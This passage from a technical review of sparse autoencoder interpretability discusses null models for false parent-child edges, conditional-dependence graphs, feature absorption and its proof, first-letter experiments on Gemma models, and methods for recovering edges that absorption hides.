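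Counting edges avoids the problem, because each shuffled copy already contains every pair. At each cut-off τ, one divides the number of edges in the shuffled data by the number in the real data:

$$\text{false-edge rate}(\tau) \approx \frac{\text{average number of edges in a shuffled copy at }\tau}{\text{number of edges in the real data at }\tau}$$

Here is an invented SAE after the removal of its dense latents, any one of which could add thousands of edges to every copy. The null shuffles over all tokens:

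| Coverage cut-off | Real edges | Edges per shuffled copy | False-edge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 6,400 | 640 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 4,500 | 180 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 3,000 | 60 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 1,600 | 24 | 1.5% |

Someone willing to accept 5% false edges would choose a cut-off of 0.7. Raising it to 0.9 would delete another 2,900 edges, of which only about 156 appear to be due to chance.

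The overall rate of false edges can hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose 150 of the 180 shuffled edges at a cut-off of 0.7 come from children that fire fewer than ten times, and these children supply only 300 of the edges in the real data. Then half of those 300 are probably false, while the rate among the other 4,200 is below 1%. It is better to compute the rate separately for children with low and high support, and for rare and frequent parents, than to choose one cut-off for everything.

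A false-edge rate counts only the kinds of false edge that the null can produce, so it means little without a description of the null. If shuffling within documents leaves 400 edges at 0.9, the rate is 25%, even though the same graph had a rate of 1.5% under a different null.

None of the published parent-child graphs described so far comes with a table like this. The closest substitute is Peng and colleagues' minimum lift, which targets the same false edges as a shuffle over all tokens. No one appears to have published results from testing parent-child edges between SAE latents against within-document shuffles, within-position shuffles, swaps with both totals fixed, or frequency-matched substitutes. Researchers have used related nulls to test other claims about latents, including which latents depend on each other, whether decoder directions follow semantic families, and what a latent means.

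### Graphs that condition on other latents

Two latents can fire together because each is related to a third. Suppose a leash latent and a kennel latent fire on many of the same tokens only because both tend to fire where the dog latent does. Then, among tokens where the dog latent fires, knowing that the leash latent fires doesn't help predict whether the kennel latent fires. The two are dependent, but conditionally independent given the dog latent.

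*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* (ICML 2026) looks for links between latents that remain after conditioning on other latents. It uses firings to narrow down each latent's candidate neighbours, estimates which ones matter with nodewise LASSO regression, and calibrates the result against resampled null data. On Gemma Scope SAEs, the graphs were sparse, stable across samples, and made up of modules whose members often had related meanings. Neither the similarity of decoder directions nor plain correlation between activations explained the graphs well.

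Nodewise LASSO tries to predict one latent's activation from the activations of the others:

$$\min_\beta\ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_t\Big(a_c(t)-\sum_{j\ne c}\beta_j\,a_j(t)\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j\ne c}|\beta_j|$$

The penalty λ sets most of the weights β to exactly zero, and the latents with non-zero weights become neighbours of latent *c*. Repeating this for every latent gives the graph. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* shows that this recovers the conditional dependences in large sparse graphs when the data follow a multivariate normal distribution. SAE activations are far from normal because they are mostly zero. A missing edge between two latents therefore shows only that neither helped much in a linear prediction of the other.

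An earlier forum post tried much the same approach on an SAE with about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 27B. Its author estimated the graph on 30 random samples of activations, each time alongside a copy with every latent's activations shuffled separately, and counted how often each edge came back:

| Edge appears in at least | Real data | Expected from shuffled data | False-edge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
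| 1 sample | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| 2 samples | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| 3 samples | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| all 30 samples | 302 | 0 | 0% |

Nearly all the edges found in only one sample could have come from the shuffled data, and requiring an edge to appear at least twice removed most of the edges that chance could explain. The same method would work for coverage. But this null shuffles each latent separately, so the 3.5% doesn't count edges between latents that merely share a topic.

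Conditioning on other latents removes some links that a hierarchy doesn't need. If the dog latent accounts for the link between the terrier and animal latents, that direct link disappears, much as it does in transitive reduction. A link between the weather and dog latents may also disappear once the blog-style latent is among the predictors. Conditioning can remove this second kind of link only if the dictionary contains a latent for whatever the pair has in common.

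The remaining edges don't show which latent is the parent. Conditional dependence is symmetric, so if the dog latent carries information about the animal latent, the animal latent also carries information about the dog latent. The two regressions give different weights, but the difference reflects the latents' scales and the other predictors in each regression, so a larger weight doesn't identify the parent. The forum post kept only the edges that appeared in both directions, which discards this difference anyway.

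Parents may also be missing from such a graph. The firings of the animal and dog latents have a correlation of 0.21, so each explains about 4% of the variation in the other. The two near-duplicate dog latents have a correlation of 0.95, so each explains about 90%. Once dog 2 is used to predict the dog latent, adding the animal latent barely improves the prediction, and the penalty may set the animal latent's weight to zero. This fits the forum post's results, where most of the smallest stable groups seemed to be duplicates. To build a hierarchy, one would merge duplicates before conditioning, use coverage to set the direction of each edge, and not delete a parent merely because it has no conditional edge.

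### Random siblings

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, tested a null for whole families. They took parent words and their children from WordNet, a database of word meanings in which apple and banana fall under fruit. For each family, they measured the gap, which is how much better the decoder directions of SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model, matched the parent than the children on average. Their theory of absorption, which they use to mean children collapsing into a shared parent direction, gives each family a threshold. The lower the threshold, the larger the gap should be.

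They chose their statistics using 50 families, then tested them unchanged on new families. With family size held constant, the correlation between threshold and gap was −0.605 at layer 6 (75 families) and −0.914 at layer 11 (41 families). For the null, they replaced each family's children with children from other families, keeping the family's size where possible, and recomputed the correlation. None of the 500 random versions matched either result, so both p-values are 0.002, the lowest that 500 draws allow. Another statistic, which used each family's average direction at layer 11, had a p-value of 0.108, meaning that about one random grouping in nine did as well. This is reassuring because it shows that not every statistic passes the test.

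An earlier failed prediction shows why the null model had to preserve family size. Before the main analysis, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues registered a different measure, the share of a family's children for which the same latent was the strongest. They predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower and got +0.41. They attributed the result mainly to family size, because a given latent is the strongest by chance for one child in three in a family of three but only one in ten in a family of ten.

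The researchers acknowledge that the null does not jointly match token frequency, decoder norm (the length of the decoder direction), depth in the hierarchy or similarity between the words. Real siblings may resemble each other in all of these. The names of common fruits, for example, occur about equally often, whereas a random family may include both a common word and a very rare one. The p-value of 0.002 therefore rules out arbitrary groups of the same size as an explanation, but not groups matched on these properties.

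The experiment tests the geometry of the dictionary and contains no co-firing edges. One could adapt the null by giving the animal latent the children of a food latent and recomputing its average coverage. However, the animal latent would cover about 2% of a cheddar latent's firings, so nearly any real family would have higher average coverage.

### A null that is too easy to beat

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines this problem for the meanings people give to latents, using four TopK SAEs on Pythia models. Each latent's meaning was the next token its firings favoured most, and the latent passed if that token was more than four times as common after its firings as in the text overall. Four fake latents per SAE had to fail: a random direction, a real latent's direction with its coordinates scrambled, the same direction with added noise, and a latent that almost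 never fires.

All 16 fakes failed, but none scored above 1.2, while the real latents used to make the scrambled and noisy copies scored between 137 and 187. The paper concedes that the set of fakes "tests little". The fakes were fairly varied, but a much more lenient threshold would also have rejected all of them.

A separate test measured whether removing a latent's contribution from the model hurt predictions of its favoured token more than other predictions. The test supported 45% of the 405 strongly associated latents that could go through the full comparison, compared with 0.5% of control latents with similar firing rates and activation strengths. So the association between a latent and its token was informative, but rejecting every fake hadn't established the meaning of the latents that passed.

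Some of the missing 55% may be due to flaws in the removal test. The experiment checked the test's sensitivity by also removing directions that should affect the favoured token. In the two SAEs for Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these. In the two for Pythia-410M, the removal often had the wrong effect, so the check couldn't validate the test. Amplifying latents where they were normally silent supported 65% of the 405, and 30% failed both tests.

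A shuffle over all tokens can be an equally easy test for parent-child edges to pass. With sparse latents, a cut-off of 0.9 and a reasonable minimum support, the shuffle will produce almost no edges. A researcher could then report a false-edge rate near zero for a graph full of blog-style parents. The null should at least come close to producing some of the edges that a critic would doubt.

Planted pairs would measure the opposite error, which is missing a real edge. One could create a child by copying a random 5% of the animal latent's firings into a new column, so that the animal latent fires wherever the child does. Deleting the animal latent's firings on 5%, 20% or 50% of the child's tokens would then show how often a parent can fail to fire before the procedure misses the edge.

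## How feature absorption removes true parents from the graph

Null models help to find false edges, but they can't recover a true parent whose coverage never reached the cut-off. Very sparse SAEs can contain many such parents, often because of feature absorption. For example, the animal latent doesn't fire on dog tokens because the dog latent already supplies the animal direction.

### Why one latent is cheaper than two

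Go back to the token "terrier", where the animal latent had activation 3 and the dog latent had activation 5. Suppose the animal and dog directions are perpendicular and have length one, and that the two latents must rebuild exactly three times the animal direction plus five times the dog direction. There are two ways to do so without error:

| | Latents that fire | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|
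| Separate latents | animal at 3, dog at 5 | 8 |
| Merged latent | one latent that points along both directions, at √(3² + 5²) | 5.83 |

Merging reduces the number of active latents by one and the sum of activations by 27%. The lower sum directly reduces an L1 penalty. TopK has no such penalty, but merging frees one of the *k* places for another latent, which can reduce the error elsewhere in the vector.

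The SAE still needs an animal latent for cats, horses and the word "animal" itself. That latent must not fire on dog tokens, or the reconstruction would contain the animal direction twice. Training can reach this arrangement gradually:

1. The dog latent's decoder direction picks up a little of the animal direction.
2. The reconstruction of dog tokens now contains too much "animal", so training lowers the animal latent's activation on those tokens.
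3. It does this by giving the animal latent's encoder row (the weights that compute its activation) a negative amount of the dog direction.
4. The sum of activations falls, which favours a further step in the same direction, until the animal latent no longer fires on dog tokens.

Chanin and colleagues prove that each such step lowers the loss. They write $f_1$ for the parent's direction and $f_2$ for the child's, let the child appear only with the parent, and give both a strength of 1. A number δ from 0 to 1 sets the degree of absorption in the two latents' encoder rows *e* and decoder directions *d*:

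$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \qquad e_2 = f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1, \qquad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

When the parent appears alone, its latent has activation 1 and the child's has 0. When both appear, the parent latent has activation 1 − δ and the child latent has 1, so the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so only the sparsity cost depends on it. If both features appear with probability $p_{11}$ and the parent alone with probability $p_{10}$, the expected sum of activations is

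$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

In the running example, if dogs appear on 0.1% of tokens and other animals on 1.9%, full absorption reduces this sum from 0.021 to 0.020 per token. The reduction is small, but no other term in the loss counteracts it.

The proof allows the child's decoder direction to grow longer as δ rises. The saving could be an artifact of this extra length, and many SAEs fix every decoder direction at length one to prevent such artifacts. With the length fixed, the child latent's activation must rise to √(1 + δ²), so the activations on a token with both features sum to (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²). This sum decreases continuously from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1, rather than to 1, so absorption still reduces the sum, but by less.

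### What trained toy SAEs learn

To test whether training finds the family of weights covered by the proof, Chanin and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial data with known features. The data had four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, one appearing in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. The SAE had four latents, and when the features were independent, each latent learned exactly one of them.

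The researchers then made one of the 5% features, the child, appear only when the 25% feature, the parent, did. The parent latent now fired only when the parent appeared without the child, and the child latent's decoder direction became the sum of the parent and child features. The SAE still learned the two unrelated features perfectly.

Two variations changed how completely the parent disappeared. Each row gives the parent latent's activation on an input that contains both features:

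| How parent and child appear | Parent's strength | Parent latent's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Child only with parent, all strengths fixed | 1.00 | 0 |
| Child only with parent, parent's strength varies | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| | 0.75 | 0 |
| Child with parent 95% of the time | 1.00 | 0.67 |

In the middle rows, the child latent supplies a fixed 0.78 of the parent's direction, and the parent latent adds whatever is missing. This matches the child latent's activation of about 1.27, since √(1² + 0.78²) ≈ 1.27. When the parent's strength falls below 0.78, nothing is missing and the parent latent doesn't fire. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption.

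They also found a clear absorption pattern in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 features, so the L1 penalty isn't essential.

### The first-letter experiments

Because nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, Chanin and colleagues studied a property that anyone can check, the first letter of a token. They used Gemma 2 2B and the public Gemma Scope SAEs. They prompted the model with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter it had to supply. They trained one linear probe (a simple classifier) per letter on the activation vectors of the new words, then looked for the SAE latent that best matched each probe.

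None of the SAEs matched the probes. At low L0, the letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many tokens. At high L0, they caught most tokens but also fired on many others.

For example, the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on the token "short". The latent for the word "short" has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the S latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly as the S latent normally does, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the model's activations.

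To check that the model uses this contribution, the researchers set one latent at a time to zero and measured how far the score for "S" fell relative to the other letters. Removing the "short" latent had an effect above 6, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared. This is strong evidence, for one token, that the effect came from the probe's direction within the latent.

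For a broader measure, they counted a token as absorbed if it met three conditions:

- The probe recognised its first letter, but none of the letter's own latents fired.
- Another latent with some of the probe's direction had the largest effect when removed.
- That effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.

The share of absorbed tokens rose as SAEs became wider or sparser. Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including some trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The count probably underestimates absorption, since it leaves out tokens on which several latents share the parent's direction or the parent fires weakly. The count also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to a later token.

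### What later measurements found

Zhang and colleagues repeated the first-letter task on 36 SAEs for the same model, using a similar criterion without the removal step. Absorption depended heavily on the type of SAE. In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 40, it affected 22 to 32% of the tokens that the probe recognised. It was at most 2.4% in TopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 or more, and at most 7.8% in ReLU SAEs. The sparsest ReLU SAEs had no real letter latents, so they missed many tokens without another latent taking over.

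In the toy model, the parent doesn't fire because the encoder row pushes its value down to zero. In real TopK SAEs, the parent's value usually stays positive, but *k* other latents have larger values. At *k* = 20, it was positive on 85 to 96% of the tokens where only a child fired, compared with 2 to 12% for a random latent. For *k* of 80 or more, the parent's median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so a slightly larger *k* wouldn't have included it.

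Zhang and colleagues found that the encoder rows of parents and children were nearly perpendicular, whereas in the toy model a fully absorbed parent's encoder row has a cosine similarity of −0.71 with its child's. The toy mechanism could still be at work, because a real letter latent has many absorbing latents, about 79 per letter in one TopK SAE with an L0 of 40. If the parent's encoder row subtracted 79 perpendicular directions equally, its cosine similarity with each would be only −1/√80, or −0.11, which might not show up clearly in any one pair.

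Across the SAEs with absorption, about half of the absorbing latents' tokens did not begin with the relevant letter, so these latents were often not children in the ordinary sense. In one SAE, a latent for "s" missed 682 test tokens that begin with S, and another latent absorbed 306 of them. That second latent responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens begin with S.

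Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other. They report that none of the 7,067 absorbing latents was nested in its parent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they measured nesting from firings, and absorption removes the shared firings that would show it. The absorbing latents' firings on tokens that don't start with the parent's letter are better evidence, because the parent shouldn't fire on those tokens even without absorption.

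A parent can also miss tokens without absorption. The latents for B and M missed many Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-" and "me-", and other latents absorbed only 7 of the 327 missed verbs that the probe recognised. Zhang and colleagues think the model itself encodes the first letters of these verbs weakly. Of all the tokens missed by the smallest latent that covers most of a letter, only 19% were absorbed.

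### How much absorption an edge survives

Suppose absorption silences the parent on a share *a* of the child's firings, and the parent fires on a share *r* of the rest. Then:

$$\text{coverage} = r(1-a)$$

An edge passes a cut-off τ only if *a* is at most 1 − τ/*r*. At a cut-off of 0.9, this limit is 10% for a perfect parent (*r* = 1) and 5% for the animal latent (*r* = 0.95). Lowering the cut-off to 0.7 raises these limits to 30% and 26%.

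Here is what happens to the animal and dog latents as absorption increases. The animal latent also becomes rarer, because it loses the firings that absorption removes:

| Share absorbed | Joint firings | Coverage | Lift | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 0.95 | 47.5 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 855 | 0.86 | 43.0 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 475 | 0.48 | 24.3 | 0.46 |
| 95% | 50 | 0.05 | 2.6 | 0.03 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |

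At 10% absorption, lift is still very high, but the edge fails a coverage cut-off of 0.9. At 95%, the relation looks like a weak association, and the weather latent, with coverage of 0.06 and lift of 3, ranks above the true parent. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 2 in a billion, which is above the threshold of 0.24 in a billion for a dictionary of 20,480 latents.

At full absorption, the parent and child latents never fire together, although chance alone would produce about 19 joint firings. This negative association doesn't identify a parent, because latents for subjects that rarely share a text, such as dogs and contract law, also fire together less often than expected by chance. Finding fully absorbed pairs requires other evidence, such as the latents' decoder directions.

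Cao and colleagues call activation coverage a necessary but insufficient condition for a parent-child relation. The claim is reasonable for concepts, and their Tree SAE guarantees coverage by letting a child fire only with its parent. In a flat dictionary, coverage isn't necessary, because an absorbed parent can have a coverage of zero.

### What disappears from the graph

With 95% absorption by the dog latent, the animal latent loses more than one edge. The second dog latent fires on nearly the same tokens as the first, so its coverage by the animal latent falls from 0.95 to at most 0.09. The terrier latent has absorbed nothing, but it fires almost entirely on dog tokens. If the silenced tokens are spread evenly, its coverage by the animal latent falls from 0.92 to about 0.1 or less. The graph then contains pet → dog → terrier, with no link to animal.

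If the dog latent absorbs the pet direction too, dog becomes a root with one descendant. The clean-up by Grandien and colleagues deletes roots with fewer than five descendants, so it would remove dog and terrier as well. Absorption may therefore be part of the reason two thirds of their flat dictionary's latents are missing from the CLIP graph, though we can't tell from their data how large a part.

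Absorption can also remove a parent from the middle of a chain. Suppose the true chain is animal → mammal → dog, and the dog latent absorbs the mammal direction but not the animal direction. The graph then lacks the edge from mammal to dog, so transitive reduction keeps the direct edge from animal to dog, which it would normally delete as redundant. As a result, the graph shows dog and mammal as siblings.

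A parent with many absorbing children can even fire less often than one of them. If the cat, horse and bird latents also absorb the animal latent, it might fire on only 900 tokens, mostly words such as "animal" and "creature". It would then be rarer than the dog latent, so any rule that requires a parent to fire more often than its child would exclude it as the dog latent's parent.

True parents are especially vulnerable to absorption because it improves sparsity only when the two features appear together. In the toy experiments, the parent latent stopped firing when the child always came with the parent, but kept an activation of 0.67 when the child sometimes came alone. Independent features kept separate latents. There is no similar reason for training to merge a dense latent unrelated to dogs with the dog latent, so the dense latent keeps its coverage of 0.92 while the animal latent's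 falls to 0.05. Raising the cut-off to remove the dense latent would also remove more true parents.

There is little evidence about which children are most affected. In the proof, the saving is proportional to the child's frequency, so the pressure toward absorption should be stronger for common children. Neither first-letter study compares common with rare children. Chanin and colleagues found that absorption varied widely between letters and between SAEs. Zhang and colleagues found that most absorbing latents respond to words or stems, often with their translations ("home", "hogar", "hjem"), and that each accounts for only about 1% of a parent's misses. A graph could therefore lose dozens of one parent's children, each for its own small set of tokens.

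Both studies measured absorption on spelling, and the nearest evidence about meaning is indirect. For each concept, Zhang and colleagues took the smallest latent that covers at least 70% of its tokens. In 60% of cases, the latents for lists such as weekdays did not fall inside the latents for broader groups such as time. For random subsets of the broader group, the figure was 13%. Absorption is one possible explanation. Another is that the model doesn't organise these words by the human categories.

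### Sparse dictionaries lose edges and dense ones add them

Coverage among first-letter latents rises steeply with L0. Other measurements by Zhang and colleagues on the same TopK SAEs, which have about 65,000 latents, show the price:

| | L0 = 40 | L0 = 160 | L0 = 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average coverage of children by the letter latent | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Share of the letter's tokens on which only a child fires | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
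| Precision of the letter latent | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Letters for which the latent fires on at least half the tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

At an L0 of 40, the letter latent is usually right when it fires, but it doesn't fire on many of its own letter's tokens. At 640, it fires whenever a child does, but also on many other tokens. If each letter has its own latent, then an average letter has about nine latents that each fire on at least half of its tokens, and about eight of those belong to other letters. A graph with a cut-off of 0.5 would give many children several wrong candidate parents, some of which would probably pass stricter cut-offs too.

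The SAE with an L0 of 160 looks like a good compromise partly because its letter latents fire so widely. Their precision is 0.42, so most of their firings are on tokens that begin with another letter. A latent that fires more widely covers more of any child, related or not, so the end of absorption explains only part of this SAE's coverage of 0.91.

The low coverage at an L0 of 40 also has more than one cause. Zhang and colleagues count a latent as a child if at least half of the tokens it fires on begin with the letter, so the parent may correctly not fire on the others. In a smaller TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents and the same L0, coverage was only 0.65, although a child fired alone on 2% of the letter's tokens. Both *r* and *a* in the formula affect coverage, so coverage alone can't separate their effects.

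Zhang and colleagues describe the change as one parent-child pair passing from absorption through nesting to a latent with many meanings. But they don't follow any individual pair, because they train the SAEs separately and report averages over letters.

For someone who can choose the SAE, the errors of a denser one are easier to fix. A letter latent that fires on a large share of all tokens has a low lift, and a shuffle over all tokens will reproduce some of its edges. But no test of firing frequency will restore the edges missing at an L0 of 40. Grandien and colleagues similarly suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent activations across a hierarchy could be more useful than a sparser one without them.

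### Soft absorption

Even where parent and child both fire, absorption can distort their strengths. In the toy SAE whose child latent supplies 0.78 of the parent's direction, a stronger child supplies more of it, and the parent latent has less to add. For a parent of strength $m_p$ and a child of strength $m_c$, a perfect reconstruction needs

$$\text{parent latent's activation} = \max(0,\ m_p - 0.78\,m_c)$$

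With the parent's strength fixed at 1, the parent latent's activation falls from 0.61 to 0.22 to zero as the child's strength rises from 0.5 to 1 to 1.5. Plain coverage counts the first two cases in full because the latent still fires, but a high enough firing threshold would exclude both.

Grandien and colleagues call this fading soft absorption, and they look for it with two scores:

- Activation dominance is the share of inputs on which the parent's activation is at least as high as the child's, among inputs where both fire.
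- Conditional correlation is the rank correlation between the parent's activation and that of its strongest child, among inputs where at least one child fires.

The flat TopK dictionary scored low on both measures, even though the graph included only pairs with a weighted coverage of at least 0.9, which were largely free of hard absorption. The Matryoshka designs reduced hard absorption but remained prone to soft absorption. In an SAE with a built-in hierarchy, parents and children fired together consistently, but their activation strengths were poorly correlated.

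The average conditional correlation was above zero for every design. Each design also had many families with a negative correlation, the pattern the formula predicts. Stronger evidence for a parent can accompany stronger evidence for its child, which raises the correlation even where absorption lowers it. A positive average is therefore compatible with some absorption in many families.

Low activation dominance is harder to interpret. It compares the raw activations of two latents, and one may have larger activations because its feature takes up more of the vector. Grandien and colleagues also point out that a model can reasonably be more confident that a picture shows an egg than that the egg came from a chicken. The negative correlations are better evidence, because a difference in scale can't produce them.

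### Other ways that co-occurring features distort latents

Absorption requires a parent latent that stops firing, but in a dictionary that is too small, the parent may have no latent at all. Suppose the dictionary has room for a dog latent and a cat latent but not an animal latent. Every dog token contains the animal direction, so including that direction in the dog latent reduces reconstruction error, and the same holds for the cat latent. The graph then has two children and no parent, and counting firings cannot reveal that both latents contain the animal direction.

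A parent latent can also pick up part of a child's direction. Suppose the dictionary has an animal latent but no dog latent, and dogs make up 5% of animal tokens. If the animal latent fires with activation 1 on every animal token, the direction with the lowest squared error is the animal direction plus 0.05 of the dog direction, because that is the average of what the latent must rebuild. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named this mixing feature hedging in a 2025 paper on narrow SAEs. Reconstruction error alone causes hedging, whereas absorption comes from the pressure to use few latents.

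A forum post on toy models shows how such mixing can change firing patterns in tied SAEs, where each latent's encoder row equals its decoder direction. Tying the weights prevents absorption in the simplest toy model, because absorption needs the two to differ. But when the SAE had 5 latents for 20 features, the latents for two children each took on part of a parent that had no latent, plus a negative amount of the other child. They then fired weakly on inputs that contained only the parent. With a threshold of zero, such weak firings could make two siblings appear to fire together.

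When the parent was instead a feature the SAE had previously represented, the SAE used two latents for mixtures of the parent and its two children, and the remaining latent moved to an unrelated feature, so none of the three features had its own latent.

Too many latents can also hide true parents, even when the original features have no hierarchy. An untied SAE with eight latents for four independent features learned an extra latent that fired when two of the features appeared together, and the separate latents for those two stopped firing on such inputs. The combined latent is a child of both because it fires only when both features are present, but its coverage by either separate latent would be close to zero.

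Splitting a parent feature across several latents can hide it even if none of them fails to fire where it should. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for tokens that begin with a capital L and another for those that begin with a lowercase l. If 60% of a lemon latent's firings are on "lemon" and 40% are on "Lemon", the lowercase latent can cover at most 0.6 of them and the capital latent at most 0.4. Neither passes a cut-off of 0.9, although one or the other fires every time the lemon latent does.

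In *HiPACE*, "absorption" has a different meaning: the children collapse into a shared parent direction.

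## Finding the edges that absorption has hidden

Low coverage can't distinguish an absorbed parent from an unrelated latent, because nearly every unrelated latent also has low coverage of the child. Other evidence can sometimes distinguish them, such as the absence of expected joint firings, the latents' decoder directions, labelled examples, the encoder's raw scores, or a second SAE trained on the same model.

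### Pairs that avoid each other

Under full absorption, the animal and dog latents never fire together. If they were independent, they would fire together about 19 times on average, and the probability of seeing no joint firings would be about 4 in a billion.

That isn't enough to pick the pair out of a dictionary. With 20,480 latents, the significance threshold after correcting for 210 million pairs is 0.24 in a billion. To pass, the dog latent would have to fire about 1,150 times without the two latents ever firing together. The terrier latent fires only 100 times per million tokens, so the same test would need a corpus nearly twelve times as large.

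Avoidance doesn't identify a parent anyway, since a latent for contract law that fires on 20,000 tokens may avoid the dog latent just as completely. Decoder directions help here, because absorption makes the child's direction similar to the parent's. The cosines below come from the toy model, with perpendicular features and equal strengths:

| Pair | Joint firings expected | Joint firings observed | Cosine of decoder directions |
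|---|---|---|---|
| animal and dog, no absorption | 20 | 950 | 0 |
| animal and dog, full absorption | 19 | 0 | 0.71 |
| dog and contract law | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| dog and cat, both absorbing animal | 1.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

A sensible screen therefore selects pairs of latents that fire together less often than chance and have similar directions. Filtering by direction first works better. Keeping only the 50 latents most similar in direction to each latent leaves about a million pairs to test, which relaxes the significance threshold to about 49 in a billion, and the dog and animal pair now passes.

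The last row of the table shows the screen's main weakness. Two siblings that have both absorbed their parent also rarely fire together, since few tokens are about both dogs and cats, and they have similar directions, since both contain the animal direction. On a large enough corpus, the screen would return dog and cat along with dog and animal. In the toy model, the parent is the latent closest to all the others, but real directions are much less tidy. The latent for "short" that Chanin and colleagues studied had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B usually have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so 0.12 is well above chance, but a search with a threshold of 0.5 would have excluded it.

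### Comparing the effects of two latents

In a forum post, three researchers described trying to automate the search using the latents' effects rather than their directions. They looked for pairs of latents that never fire together but change later layers of the model in similar ways.

Their reasoning used a second SAE, trained on a later layer. Suppose it has one latent that responds to the word "short" and another that responds to any word beginning with S. In the first SAE, the "short" latent has absorbed the "starts with S" direction, so setting it to zero weakens both latents in the second SAE. Setting the first SAE's S latent to zero on a word like "Sam" weakens only the second SAE's S latent. The two lists of effects overlap, which indicates the shared direction. The researchers measured this overlap as the cosine similarity between the lists, using Gemma 2 2B and SAEs from Gemma Scope.

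By their own account, it didn't work. They had hoped that the scores would form two groups, one for absorbed pairs and one for the rest. The scores formed a single group, and the researchers could pick out plausible cases of absorption from both ends of the range. They described three kinds of false match:

- Some pairs seemed unrelated. Their effects may have been similar by coincidence, which more data might fix.
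- Some pairs did fire together once someone wrote a suitable sentence. A latent for words beginning with E and one for elephants and their relatives, for example, could both fire on "elephant". The counts already covered about a million prompts, so the researchers suggested asking a language model to write such test sentences.
- Some pairs were latents for single tokens, such as "Barack" and "Obama". These can never fire on the same token, but they naturally have similar effects.

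The method could also fail in theory if the second SAE has absorbed the same direction in the same way. Setting the first SAE's "short" latent to zero would then change only the second SAE's "short" latent, and setting the first SAE's S latent to zero would change only the second SAE's S latent, so the two lists would not overlap. The researchers suggested using an SAE trained on the same layer from a different random starting point, hoping it would absorb different things.

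The single-token pairs are also a problem for the screen based on decoder directions. Latents for the first names and surnames of the same people rarely fire on the same token and probably push the model in similar directions, but neither feature implies the other.

### Using labels where they exist

With labelled examples, we know which tokens the parent should fire on. Chanin and colleagues had such labels for first letters, and in *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) turned that group's measurement into a standard score for any SAE. It is one of eight evaluations they ran on more than 200 SAEs.

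The 2024 measurement left out tokens on which the letter latent fires weakly or several latents share its direction. Karvonen and colleagues found such cases when they inspected SAEs by hand, and changed the score to count them. Suppose the S latent fires on "short" at a tenth of its usual strength, and latents for "short" and for adjectives of size each supply about half of the rest. The old conditions exclude this token both because the S latent still fires weakly and because two latents supply the rest. The new score is designed to count it, and also works at every layer.

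Absorption can vary widely between SAEs. Shen and colleagues measured absorption of 51% for a flat SAE on Gemma 2 2B and 13% for a Matryoshka SAE, both with an L0 of 50. A graph built from the flat SAE would presumably be missing far more edges.

The score is a single number for an SAE, not a list of missing edges, but the same idea can recover edges for one parent at a time. For the animal latent, one would do the following:

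1. Collect animal words, for instance from WordNet, along with other words of similar frequency, and train a linear probe to tell their activation vectors apart.
2. Find the latents that match the probe best. These should include the animal latent.
3. On the animal tokens that the probe recognises but these latents miss, record which other latents fire and have some of the probe's direction in their decoder direction.
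4. Treat the latents that come up repeatedly as candidate children.

The last step needs care, because about half of the tokens that activated Zhang and colleagues' absorbing latents didn't begin with the right letter. A candidate should count as a child only if the probe also recognises most of the other tokens that activate it.

This method can't be extended to a whole dictionary without labels. First letters are easy to label because there are only 26 and a program can read them off. An SAE with 20,480 latents would need a labelled set for every concept that might be a parent, and someone would have to think of each concept without knowing whether the model has a feature for it, as with Alaska. Abstract parents, such as deception, are the hardest to label, and they are often the ones a safety researcher cares about.

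### Looking at the parent's score before the activation function

The encoder gives every latent a score on every token before applying the activation function σ. An absorbed parent's score can be in one of two states, only one of which is easy to repair.

In the toy model, the parent's encoder row subtracts the child's direction scaled by δ, the degree of absorption. If an activation vector contains the animal direction at strength 3 and the dog direction at strength 5, the animal latent's score is 3 − 5δ. This is 1 at δ = 0.4, 0 at δ = 0.6 and −2 at δ = 1. In the last case, lowering the threshold to −2.5 would let the animal latent fire on dog tokens, but it would also fire on every token that contains neither direction, where its score is 0.

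In a TopK SAE, the animal latent may instead have a positive score and not fire because *k* other latents score higher. Zhang and colleagues call this rank interference. They show how it works with three latents whose scores depend on a single number *x*, with *k* = 2:

| *x* | Latent 1: score 1 | Latent 2: score *x* + 2 | Latent 3: score 2 − *x* | Does latent 1 fire? |
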